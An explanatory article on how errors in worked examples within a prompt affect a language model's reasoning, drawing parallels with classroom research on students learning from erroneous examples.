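# How flawed worked examples in a prompt spread errors into a language model's reasoning

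## How examples in a prompt steer a model

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt, the text supplied by a user or another program. It calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Everything in the prompt affects those probabilities, so people put a few solved examples before the question they want answered. The model then tends to follow the examples' method, layout, or both.

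A model given a faulty worked example in its prompt may repeat the mistake in its own reasoning or ignore it, and under some conditions it reasons better than it would have without the example. Education researchers had earlier asked how incorrect worked examples affect students.

### Learning without training

The older way to fit a language model to a task is fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples to change its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, without changing those weights. They wrote the task into the prompt as an instruction, followed by zero or more demonstrations and then the question to answer. A demonstration is a solved example of a different problem. A "zero-shot" prompt has no demonstrations, a "one-shot"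 prompt has one, and a "few-shot" prompt has several. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

In-context learning is when a model adapts to a task using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The model may not be learning anything new, since Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training.

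Those demonstrations mostly paired a question with a bare answer, which worked poorly for problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps. In one demonstration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The bare version gives only the total, 11. The longer version first shows that the 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The test question described a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After the bare demonstration, the model answered 27. After the longer one, it wrote out its own steps and reached the correct answer, 9.

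A chain of thought is reasoning written out step by step before the answer, and the written steps in a demonstration are its rationale. With eight demonstrations that included rationales, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, got the best score then known on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Among the models of 2022, only those with roughly 100 billion weights or more improved when given rationales. Wei and colleagues also tested demonstrations with the reasoning placed after the answer, and the models did about as well as with no reasoning. Models therefore appear to use the steps to reach the answer, so a wrong step can also affect the answer.

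Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, write a prompt of this kind as a list:

[x₁, T₁, y₁, x₂, T₂, y₂, …, xₙ, Tₙ, yₙ, x_test]

Each x is a question, each T a rationale and each y an answer. The list ends with a test question, for which the model supplies the rationale and answer. Any T or y can contain an error, and errors can easily get in because the examples in real prompts come from crowdsourcing platforms, dialogue systems and the output of other models, as well as from careful authors.

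### Five ways to spoil an example

A prompt might contain a single demonstration with the question "If 3 pens cost $2, how much do 12 pens cost?" The rationale is 12 / 3 = 4, then 4 × 2 = 8, and the answer is 8.

The test question follows: "If 5 notebooks cost $4, how much do 20 cost?" The same method gives 20 / 5 = 4, then 4 × $4 = $16.

The table shows five ways to introduce a flaw into the demonstration while leaving the test question unchanged. For each one, it gives the answer a model would reach on the notebook question if it repeated the flaw.

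| Flaw in the pens demonstration | Rationale shown | Answer shown | Notebooks answer if the model carries the flaw over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slip | 12 / 3 = 5; 5 × 2 = 10 | 10 | 20, if the division again comes out one too high |
| Wrong method | 12 × 2 = 24 | 24 | 80 |
| False step, never used | 12 / 3 = 4; 3 + 2 = 6; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 16, the right answer |
| Correct steps, wrong answer line | 12 / 3 = 4; 4 × 2 = 8 | 9 | Unclear: 17 if the model adds one again, 9 if it repeats the number |
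| True but irrelevant step | 12 / 3 = 4; a dozen is 12; 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 16, the right answer |

The wrong method is the easiest of these to transfer to a new problem. It treats the price of a pack as the price of one item, and it can be applied to the notebooks as readily as to the pens, giving 20 × 4 = 80. An arithmetic slip is tied to specific numbers, so it is much less clear what repeating it with other numbers would mean.

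Researchers who say they tested "errors in examples" may have tested any of the five types. Zhou and colleagues inserted irrelevant or false steps but kept every question and answer correct, so their experiments cover irrelevant steps and false steps that the solution does not use. In one of their demonstrations, on addition in base 9, the line "13 + 8 = 21" appears halfway through, but the rest of the calculation does not use it. Such examples are a fair test of whether unneeded steps distract a model, but they show little about whether it would adopt a wrong method that leads to a wrong answer. The types of error also differ widely in how much damage they do.

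### Models that check their work

Models from 2020 to 2022 wrote only a short chain of thought. A reasoning model is trained to reason at length before it answers, which includes checking its work and backtracking. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one way to train such a model. The company started with an ordinary language model and had it write 16 attempts at each problem. A simple rule scored each attempt on its final answer and format, but not on its reasoning, and training made the better-scoring attempts more likely. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, it began to break off and redo its steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

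Even if such a model detects that 12 / 3 is not 5, as it may well do, the error could still influence its reasoning. The model also doesn't need to check that line to answer the notebooks question, which doesn't depend on it.

Prompt writers also have less reason to include examples for reasoning models than they had in 2022, though some still do. DeepSeek-AI found that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the performance of DeepSeek-R1 and recommended stating the problem without examples. OpenAI gives milder advice for its own reasoning models, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. It recommends trying without examples first, adding a few if the output has to meet complex requirements, and making sure they closely match the instructions.

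### Demonstration, draft and partial solution

Besides demonstrations, flawed reasoning can reach a model through drafts and partial solutions. A draft is an earlier attempt at the problem the model now has to solve. For example, a prompt might contain the notebooks question, somebody's attempt at it ("20 × 4 = 80") and a request to check the attempt and solve the problem. A partial solution is the start of a solution, such as "20 / 5 = 5", that the model has to continue.

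Most corruption studies, experiments that insert known errors and measure the change in a model's answers, use only one of these placements. Zhou and colleagues put the errors in demonstrations. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or two wrong drafts and told them to check each before solving the problem afresh. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered the opening steps of GSM8K solutions and had 13 models finish them. In one problem, a player joins 9 groups with 4 other people in each, and the altered opening reads 9 × 4 = 15.

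There are good reasons not to pool the results for demonstrations, drafts and partial solutions, since the model can carry over different things from each. The numbers in a demonstration about pens are useless for a question about notebooks, so the model can take only a procedure or a habit from it. A draft offers a candidate answer, 80, to the question at hand. In a partial solution, the error comes before everything the model has yet to write. After 20 / 5 = 5, the next step is 5 × 4 = 20, and the model gets to 16 only by going back to fix the division. An arithmetic slip that is nearly harmless in a demonstration can therefore lead to a wrong answer in a partial solution.

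The model's task also differs between demonstrations, drafts and partial solutions. A demonstration is meant to be imitated, so a model that follows a bad one is in a sense doing as it was told. The prompts in *Contextual Drag* instruct the model to scrutinize a draft. A model given a partial solution is expected to continue it, and in ordinary text a sentence rarely corrects the one before it.

The best evidence that placement matters by itself comes from Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*. Tsui put the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contained the wrong statement, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the identical words stood in the model's own reply, and the model went on from there. Tsui then computed a "blind spot" for each model:

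blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means the error's placement made no difference, and 100% means the model never recovered from an error in its own reply. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. At that value, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message recovers from only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had the knowledge to correct the errors.

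Moving the error into the user's message also gives the model a new turn in which to respond, so Tsui's design cannot separate the effect of that turn from the effect of who wrote the error. Planted errors are also probably easier to catch than real ones. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made by themselves into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The comparison is relevant to drafts and partial solutions, but it included no demonstrations, so it provides no estimate of how often a flawed worked example would cause an error in a new problem.

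### Accuracy loss and copying rate

If a model solves fewer notebook problems after the wrong-method demonstration than after the sound one, the difference is its accuracy loss. Most studies report this loss in some form. Aravindan and Kejriwal instead report robustness, which is accuracy after the corrupted opening divided by accuracy after the clean one. A fall from 90% to 60% is a loss of 30 points or a robustness of 0.67, but neither figure shows which answers were wrong.

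Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each solve 90 of 100 problems like the notebooks one after a correct demonstration, but only 60 after the demonstration with the wrong method. Both lose 30 points of accuracy. Of Model A's 40 wrong answers, 33 match the result of multiplying the number of items by the pack price, such as 80 for the notebooks problem. Only 3 of Model B's 40 wrong answers fit that pattern, and the rest are numbers with no common source, such as 12, 25 and 100. The copying rate, the share of all answers that match the result of the flawed method, is 33% for A and 3% for B. Because Model A adopted the wrong method and Model B mostly made unrelated errors, a remedy that works for one might not help the other.

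The copying rate needs its own baseline, because a careless solver could easily multiply 20 by 4 without having seen a flawed demonstration. Some answers of 80 would therefore appear after a sound demonstration too. If 9 of model A's 10 wrong answers after the sound demonstration were 80, the flawed demonstration would have added only 24 of the 33 answers of 80.

Accuracy can fall even when the examples contain no planted error. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families, high-quality demonstrations that DeepSeek-R1 had written for closely related problems. Compared with giving the models only the question, adding one demonstration lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 6 to 16%, and adding three lowered it by up to 35%. A researcher who compared a flawed demonstration with no demonstration would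 therefore blame the flaw for a loss that good demonstrations also cause. The fair comparison is with a sound demonstration of the same length and subject.

Some of that loss still came from copying, but the model copied steps that were correct in the demonstration. In one case, the demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums near 18, which suited its question. The test question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, and the model reused the sums of 18 even though they did not fit the new problem.

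Demonstrations can also raise a score without improving the model's reasoning. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) noticed that common grading scripts for GSM8K took the last number in a model's output as its answer, while models without demonstrations tended to put the answer in a marked box. The scripts therefore marked correct answers wrong, and demonstrations seemed to improve reasoning when they had mostly changed the layout. With the grading fixed, demonstrations no longer helped stronger models such as the larger Qwen2.5 ones, though older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from them. For an older model, then, even a flawed demonstration could raise accuracy above the level without demonstrations while the model copies the flaw, so accuracy loss would be negative even though the copying rate was above zero.

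The idea of predicting a model's wrong answer in advance goes back at least to *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied text classification. The researchers relabelled their demonstrations by a fixed rotation, so that every text of one category carried the label of the next. A model that copies this scheme will choose the rotated label for a new text, while a confused model will spread its errors over all the labels. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the preference for the rotated label climbed steadily and had doubled after 40 false demonstrations. The method needs at least three categories, because with two there is only one wrong label, and copying and confusion look the same. Random labels, which contain no scheme to copy, also lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 15 points compared with correct ones.

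Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built a test on the same principle for newer models, with made-up words. The prompt defines an ending for each of four meanings, say -il for "small", -or for "big", -um for "one" and -nak for "many". It then shows three of the four combinations and asks for the missing one, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak. Reusing the ending from the nearest example, "big one zud = zud-or-um", gives wug-or-um. Here every demonstration is correct, and copying is still the wrong thing to do. The measure is

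P(copy) = p(copied answer) / (p(copied answer) + p(correct answer))

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight had at most 0.30, and three fell in between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the definitions. P(copy) measures a model's preference between only two candidate answers, so a model that mostly produces some third word can still have a high P(copy). It therefore differs from a copying rate, which counts how often a model actually gives the copied answer.

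Papers use similar names for different measures of copying. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) defines "copy rate" as the share of predictions that match the last demonstration's label, whether or not that label is right for the new image. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) reports copying errors as a share of all errors. By that measure, model A above would score 33 out of 40, or about 83%, although its copying rate is 33%.

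Some flaws don't change the final answer. A model that imitates the unused false step in the pens demonstration would add a false statement to its notebooks solution and still answer 16. Copying the arithmetic slip would produce 20, but 20 also appears in the question, so a confused model might simply repeat it. Detecting imitation in these cases requires comparing the steps. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues compared steps in the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four given numbers to make 24. They drew each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one.

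## When students learn from wrong worked examples

Mathematics teachers have long worried that students will copy mistakes from examples. Zhao and Acosta-Tello (2016), in *The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Students’ Learning of Equation Solving*, describe teachers who avoid discussing errors in class because they expect students to recall them when solving problems themselves. Education researchers have tested this worry in dozens of experiments. On average, students who studied wrong examples learned slightly more than students in the comparison groups, but the results depend a good deal on who the students are and what they do with the error.

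### The worked-example effect

In a classroom, a worked example is a problem with a step-by-step solution, much like a demonstration in a prompt. In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper reported that students learned more when solved problems replaced some of their practice problems. Other researchers have since replicated this result, called the worked-example effect, many times.

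The usual explanation is cognitive load theory, which Wesenberg and colleagues (2022) set out in *The influence of the order and congruency of correct and erroneous worked examples*. Working memory can hold only a few items at once. A beginner solving 3x − 4 = 5 has to keep the equation and the goal in mind, think of possible moves and judge which one brings the goal closer. This search uses working memory that the student needs to notice the general method. A worked example removes the search, so the student can study the steps.

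With practice, a student comes to treat several steps as one familiar unit, which takes up less working memory. Once students know a method, they often gain more from solving problems than from reading solutions. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect.

### Why a wrong example might help or harm

Suppose a student reads 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Whoever wrote this added the numerators and then the denominators, but the correct answer is 5/6. In *Refuting Misconceptions*, Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020) attribute this kind of mistake to natural number bias, the habit of treating a fraction as two separate whole numbers, which many adults still have. Like the wrong method in the pens demonstration, the mistake carries over easily to new problems. A student who has adopted it will answer 1/4 + 2/3 with 3/7 instead of 11/12.

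A wrong worked example might help by teaching the student what not to do, which researchers call negative knowledge. *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) draws on the psychologist Robert Siegler's theory that people know several strategies for a problem, which compete each time the problem comes up. A student who learns that adding the denominators fails when adding fractions is then more likely to choose a common denominator.

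Wrong examples may also prompt more thought than correct ones. Students can easily accept a correct solution without asking why it works. To explain why 2/5 is wrong, they need a reason, for instance that 2/5 is less than 1/2, one of the fractions being added. Students who have been adding denominators also see their method presented as a mistake, which may lead them to doubt it.

The most obvious risk is that students will remember the error as a correct method. Adding across looks plausible because multiplying across is the right way to multiply fractions (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6). Wrong examples may also overload students, who, according to Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, have to recall the correct steps, find the wrong one, explain why it is wrong and correct it, all while holding the rest in working memory. In *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues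 (2019) found signs that students are more confused and frustrated by wrong examples than by ordinary problem-solving.

Most of the experiments only weakly test whether students will learn an error as correct, because the researchers told students that the example was wrong. Zhao and Acosta-Tello put a cross beside the wrong step, and Wesenberg and colleagues labelled the whole solution as erroneous. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues attributed each error to a fictional student and asked participants to identify it. A flawed demonstration that gets into a prompt by accident is more like a textbook misprint, which students read without warning.

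### The average effect

In *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research*, Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss (2025) pooled 177 results from 42 papers. The experiments compared wrong examples with correct examples or with problem-solving. The average effect of wrong examples was positive but small (g = .136).

The statistic g, short for Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread of their scores:

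g = J × (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the average, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly for small groups. In Zhao and Acosta-Tello's experiment, one group that saw a wrong example averaged 8.50 points out of 15, and the group that saw only correct ones averaged 6.80. The standard deviation was about 4.5, so g is about 0.37. The overall average of .136 would amount to a gain of about 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points. It would also put the average student in the wrong-example group above about 55% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

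Alemdag and colleagues also looked for conditions that change how much wrong examples help. The examples helped more when students had to explain the error, or received an explanation of it, than when there was no explanation.

The figure of .136 combines two comparisons that a teacher would want to see separately. One compares studying wrong examples with only solving problems, so any gain may come partly from having a worked solution to read, right or wrong. The other compares wrong examples with correct ones, which is a better test of whether the error itself is useful.

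An earlier meta-analysis by Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023), *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, found larger effects in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used only incorrect ones or a mixture. It pooled 55 studies of worked examples of all kinds and found an average g of 0.48. The average effect was medium-sized whether students used the examples to learn a new skill or to practice.

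This ranking of example types comes from comparing studies that also differ in their students, topics and tests, and it may not be very stable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, covered 49 studies from 40 articles, only seven of which used incorrect examples. In that version, the type of example made no significant difference, nor did grade level, mathematical content or the format in which students received the examples. The individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of the 185 were negative, so the average is a poor guide to the effect in any one classroom.

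The averages of 0.48 and .136 are compatible. If a wrong example is better than no example but worse than a correct one, its advantage would shrink once the comparison included correct examples.

The two meta-analyses are harder to reconcile on self-explanation. In the mathematics studies, prompts asking students to explain the example were associated with smaller effects, while Alemdag and colleagues found that explaining the error was associated with larger ones. The most likely reason is that most of the mathematics studies used correct examples. Explaining a step that is already clear may add work with little benefit, whereas students who aren't asked to explain a wrong step may not notice the error. Neither meta-analysis tested this explanation directly.

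### Prior knowledge and marked errors

Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl published the best-known experiment on prior knowledge in 2007. They asked university students to explain worked solutions to probability problems. Some students received only correct solutions, while others received a mixture of correct and wrong ones. Students who knew more beforehand learned more from the mixture, and students who knew less learned more from correct solutions alone.

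Große and Renkl also highlighted the errors for some students. Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews (2016) report in *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?* that novices did significantly better with the highlighting, while advanced students gained nothing from it. A plausible explanation is that advanced students could find the errors by themselves, while novices needed them marked before they could think about what was wrong.

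Later results are mixed. Tim Heemsoth and Aiso Heinze taught fractions to sixth-graders, compared the weakest quarter of students with the strongest, and found the same pattern as Große and Renkl. Wesenberg and colleagues point out that the pattern disappeared in a regression that used every student's score. In contrast, Barbieri and Booth's *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2016) found that wrong examples especially helped students with low prior knowledge. That experiment had a high dropout rate, and a US government review in June 2026 accepted it only with reservations.

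Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues also found tentative evidence that wrong examples help weaker students. They built two versions of a computer tutor for fraction arithmetic and tested them on 75 undergraduates. Both gave practice problems, hints and feedback, and one also showed wrong examples. Overall, the two groups improved by similar amounts. Among students with low initial scores, those who saw wrong examples gained 5.59 points on an 18-point test, against 3.47 for the others. Students with high initial scores gained 1.00 point with wrong examples and 2.00 without. The difference between these patterns just missed statistical significance (p = .058).

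Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies used different comparison groups. Große and Renkl, like Heemsoth and Heinze, compared wrong examples with correct ones, and weaker students did better with the correct ones. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues compared wrong examples with problem-solving, and Barbieri and Booth used a combined comparison group of students who had either correct examples or only problems. A weak student might well learn more from a wrong example than from solving problems without examples, and more still from a correct example.

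That does not explain Zhao and Acosta-Tello's results. They tested 90 fourth-graders in Dalian, China, none of whom could yet solve an equation with brackets. Every student had ten minutes to study two examples. One group saw a correct example and a wrong one, with the error marked and the right step supplied. Another saw the same kind of pair, with the error marked and the rule explained. The control group saw two correct examples and an explanation. The wrong example turned 3 + 2(x + 1) = 7 into 3 + 2x + 1 = 7, which multiplies only the first term in the brackets by 2.

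| Students' prior knowledge | Error marked, right step supplied | Error marked, rule explained | Two correct examples, rule explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12.60 | 11.93 | 10.67 |
| Low | 4.40 | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| All | 8.50 | 7.97 | 6.80 |

Both groups that saw a marked error beat the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Weaker students gained almost as much as stronger ones, although they still solved few of the problems. Zhao and Acosta-Tello nevertheless recommend wrong examples for students with a good foundation, a restriction their scores do not support. Since every error was marked, the result fits Große and Renkl's finding that highlighting helps novices. Zhao and Acosta-Tello had no group with unmarked errors, so they could not measure how much the marking contributed.

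### Explaining the error

Stark, Kopp and Fischer randomly assigned 153 medical students to four groups. The students studied cases with or without errors in the worked diagnosis, and received either detailed feedback or only the correct result. Examples with errors helped them learn to diagnose mainly when they also received detailed feedback. Differences in prior knowledge and study time did not explain the result.

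Younger students also benefit more from wrong examples when they get help. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimitra Tsovaltzi and others in which sixth-graders studied wrong fraction examples on a computer. The students' ability to monitor their own reasoning improved more when the program offered interactive help with the errors. Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reviewed 40 studies in 2025 and concluded that the benefit depends strongly on the prompts and feedback that come with the error, the difficulty of the task and the learner's prior knowledge. The University of Maine at Presque Isle summarises their review in *Wrong answers, right learning*.

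Barbieri and Silla reanalysed a classroom experiment with 206 algebra students, most of them in eighth grade, to study what the students wrote in their explanations. One group explained correct examples, another explained wrong ones, and a third saw correct examples but had to think about a mistake somebody might make. A control group only solved problems. Only the students who explained wrong examples solved equations better than the control group. Their explanations referred more often to the principles behind the procedures, and this difference statistically accounted for their advantage over the other two example groups.

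The finding suggests that seeing an error focuses students on the procedure in a way that being warned of a possible error does not. This is weaker evidence than the experiment's main comparison because Barbieri and Silla could assign students to an example type but could not control the quality of their explanations. Some students may have written better explanations because they already understood the procedure.

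### Pairing wrong and correct solutions

When a correct solution appears beside a wrong one, the student can compare them to find the error. In the fraction example, the student could compare 2/5 with 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6 and see where the calculations differ. Durkin (2009), in *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, tested this with 74 fourth- and fifth-graders learning about the size of decimals. Half compared a correct example with an incorrect one, and the rest compared two correct examples. The first group learned the procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. They also talked more about correct concepts while working, even though their materials contained more errors. Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson published the study in 2012, and other researchers often cite it as evidence for pairing correct and incorrect examples.

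Durkin then ran a larger experiment on the same topic and did not find the same benefit. In *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), 342 students either compared wrong and correct examples, studied them one after another, or studied only correct examples. The three groups did not differ overall in conceptual knowledge, procedural knowledge, or the number of errors that reflected a misconception. Students who began with few misconceptions learned procedures better by studying the examples one after another than by comparing them. After the lessons, about 36% of students were still highly confident when they made errors.

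The larger experiment deserves more weight than the smaller one, at least on whether pairing reliably helps. Durkin suggests that comparison may overwhelm some students and that future work should give them more guidance. This would fit the results on explanation, but it is a post hoc interpretation.

Barbieri and Devlin (2024), in *Targeting fraction misconceptions and reducing high confidence errors in an online tutor*, found more support for pairing correct and incorrect examples. They recruited 130 students from fourth to eleventh grade who had just got a problem on equivalent fractions wrong. Students who studied both types of example outperformed students who studied only one, and they made fewer high-confidence mistakes. But a control group that solved problems with corrective feedback did just as well as the students who studied both types. The analysis combined students who saw only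 correct examples with those who saw only wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much each of those groups learned.

### Slips and deeper errors

A student can learn from an error only after noticing it, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) gave 128 students program code with syntactic errors, semantic errors, both or neither. A syntactic error, such as a missing bracket, makes the code invalid. A semantic error, such as a loop that stops one step early, leaves the code valid but makes the program do the wrong thing.

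The novice programmers found and fixed the syntactic errors fairly accurately, and those who did so learned more. They rarely detected the semantic errors, which had no measurable effect on learning in either direction. But Beege and colleagues chose simple syntactic errors and complex semantic ones, so the difference could be due to difficulty as much as to type. Students might learn as much from a semantic error that is easy to spot as from a missing bracket.

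Classroom research also offers little on plain arithmetic slips, such as 12 / 3 = 5 in the pens problem. Wesenberg and colleagues deliberately chose conceptual errors rather than random miscalculations, as most other researchers in the field do. Teachers have good reasons to be interested in misconceptions, but this focus leaves little evidence for predicting the effect of a single wrong number.

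### Order of presentation

Psychologists disagree about whether a correct or a wrong example should come first. Proponents of cognitive load theory favour starting with the correct example because it gives novices a method for recognising the error. Proponents of productive failure argue that an early struggle shows students what they don't know and prepares them for the correct method.

Wesenberg and colleagues tested the order with 83 university students and an unfamiliar set of calculation tricks from "Vedic mathematics". To multiply 61 by 26, for example, the student works out 6 × 2 = 12 for the hundreds, 6 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 38 for the tens and 1 × 6 = 6 for the units, which gives 1,586. One planted error left out part of the middle sum, which here would give 36 instead of 38 and a result of 1,566.

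Every student first read an explanation of the rule, then saw a correct and a wrong example in either order. Half of them saw two examples of the same problem, and the rest saw examples of different problems. Neither the order nor the choice of problem had a significant effect on test scores. Students who saw the wrong example first rated the material as harder, with an average of 34.0 against 31.1 on a scale from 6 to 42. Higher ratings went with lower scores in two of the three units, so seeing the wrong example first may indirectly lower scores by a small amount. Students who saw the wrong example first also judged their own performance more accurately, underestimating their later scores by about 12 percentage points, compared with 23 for the other group.

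The experiment was too small to detect anything but a fairly strong effect of order, so a weaker one may exist. Students had also read the rule before either example, which probably reduced any influence of the first example.

### Did students copy the errors?

Most of these experiments measured how many answers students got right. Only three of the 40 articles in the analysis by Clerjuste and colleagues reported on students' errors. Most corruption studies have the same gap, because they report accuracy but not copying.

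Researchers who did count errors found little sign that students copied the wrong examples. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues recorded how often students treated numerators and denominators as separate whole numbers, the mistake behind 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. On the addition problems, students gave 46 such answers before the tutoring and 20 afterwards, and the number fell both in the group that had been shown the error and in the group that had not. The paper's text and table disagree about which group had which totals, so we cannot tell whether the wrong examples reduced the mistake further.

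Barbieri and Silla's data are more informative because each example came with a practice problem on which the student could have immediately repeated the error. All three groups that studied examples, including the one shown errors, learned more algebra concepts than the control group. Making fewer of the targeted errors on the practice problems helped explain this difference.

Some students learned to find errors without improving much in other ways. Chen and colleagues added wrong examples to a tutoring program for SQL, a language for querying databases, and asked students to repair them. Their overall test scores did not differ from those of students who saw only correct examples. On debugging questions, novices who repaired wrong examples raised their scores from 39% to 88%. The other novices went from 42% to 57%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Only 26 of the 64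 participants finished the experiment, which left six novices in each group.

### Predictions for another kind of learner

Students usually hand in the examples before the test, so an error can influence their answers only through memory. A language model still has the example in its prompt while it writes its answer. This could make it much easier for the model to copy the error, but also to check the example again.

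Some benefits for students also appear only later. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) had 208 middle-school students either correct a fictional classmate's errors with decimals or solve equivalent problems with feedback. Those who corrected errors did better on a delayed test. When Bruce McLaren and others repeated the experiment with more students, the advantage again appeared on the delayed test but not on the immediate one. A model that learns only from its prompt has no comparable period in which to absorb a lesson.

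The classroom results suggest five conditions that might matter for a model too. The evidence is strongest for explanation, which a meta-analysis and the experiment with medical students both support. It is weakest for ability and pairing, where experiments contradict each other. The five do not include order, because the only direct test of it found no effect on learning. Unless otherwise noted, the predictions below are for a demonstration with a wrong method, like the one about pens. Researchers have since tested marking and explanation on models.

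| Condition | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Solvers that can already do such problems copy the method less often than weaker ones | Strong and weak solvers have the same copying rate |
| Marking | Pointing to the wrong step reduces copying, mainly in weaker solvers | The mark makes no difference, or helps only strong solvers |
| Explanation | Saying why the step is wrong helps more than marking it | A bare mark works equally well |
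| Pairing | Adding a correct solution to the same problem reduces copying | The solver copies the wrong method as often as before |
| Error type | An error that the solver can easily detect does less harm than a plausible wrong method | Both raise the number of wrong answers equally |

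## What a model takes from an example

A model can pick up at least five things from the correct pens demonstration. The layout is a line of arithmetic followed by an answer. The answer is a number of dollars, which narrows the possible answers to the next question. The topic is shopping. The question and answer follow the rule that cost rises in proportion to the number of pens. The steps show the method of dividing to find the number of packs, then multiplying by the price of a pack.

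The rule determines which answer is right, and the method is one way of reaching it. A person could also get $8 by finding the price of one pen and multiplying by 12. A demonstration can show a good method but break the rule, as when its steps are sound but its answer is 9. It can also follow the rule without showing a usable method, if it reaches 8 through nonsensical steps.

An error can affect the next answer only if it is in a part of the demonstration that the model uses. A model that learned in training to solve price problems may take only the layout from the pens example, in which case a wrong step would do little harm. From 2022 onwards, researchers tested which parts models use by corrupting one part of the demonstrations and leaving the rest unchanged.

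### Random labels

The first well-known result suggested that models hardly used the rule. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied classification and multiple-choice questions, where a demonstration is a text with a label, such as a film review marked "positive". They gave each model 16 demonstrations with correct labels, 16 with random labels, or no demonstrations. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

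The experiments covered 26 datasets and six language models, which ranged from 774 million to 175 billion weights. Min and colleagues used each model in two ways and counted the results as 12 models. With the direct method, the model picks the most probable label given the text, while with the "channel" method it picks the label that makes the text most probable.

Accuracy often fell further when the researchers spoiled other parts of the demonstrations. Replacing the texts with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but hardly at all with the channel method. When the demonstrations contained only texts or only labels, they were about as useless as having none. The models therefore seemed to take the layout, the topic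 and the range of answers from the prompt, and to rely on their training for the rule that links a text to its label, such as that praise is positive.

Some individual results differed greatly from the averages. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply to Min and colleagues, examined such experiments more closely and found that models were insensitive to labels in some settings but not in others.

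### Flipped labels

Random labels are also a weak test of whether a model will follow a wrong rule, because they contain no rule. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are right, and each demonstration's label is unrelated to its text. If a researcher instead swaps "positive" and "negative" throughout, the labels are all wrong but consistent. The demonstrations then show the reversed rule as clearly as correct ones show the usual rule.

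A model that ignores labels would score the same after random labels as after flipped ones. A model that follows a rule when the prompt contains one, and otherwise relies on its training, would do nearly as well after random labels as after correct ones, but would get most answers wrong after flipped ones. The small losses that Min and colleagues found with random labels fit both kinds of model.

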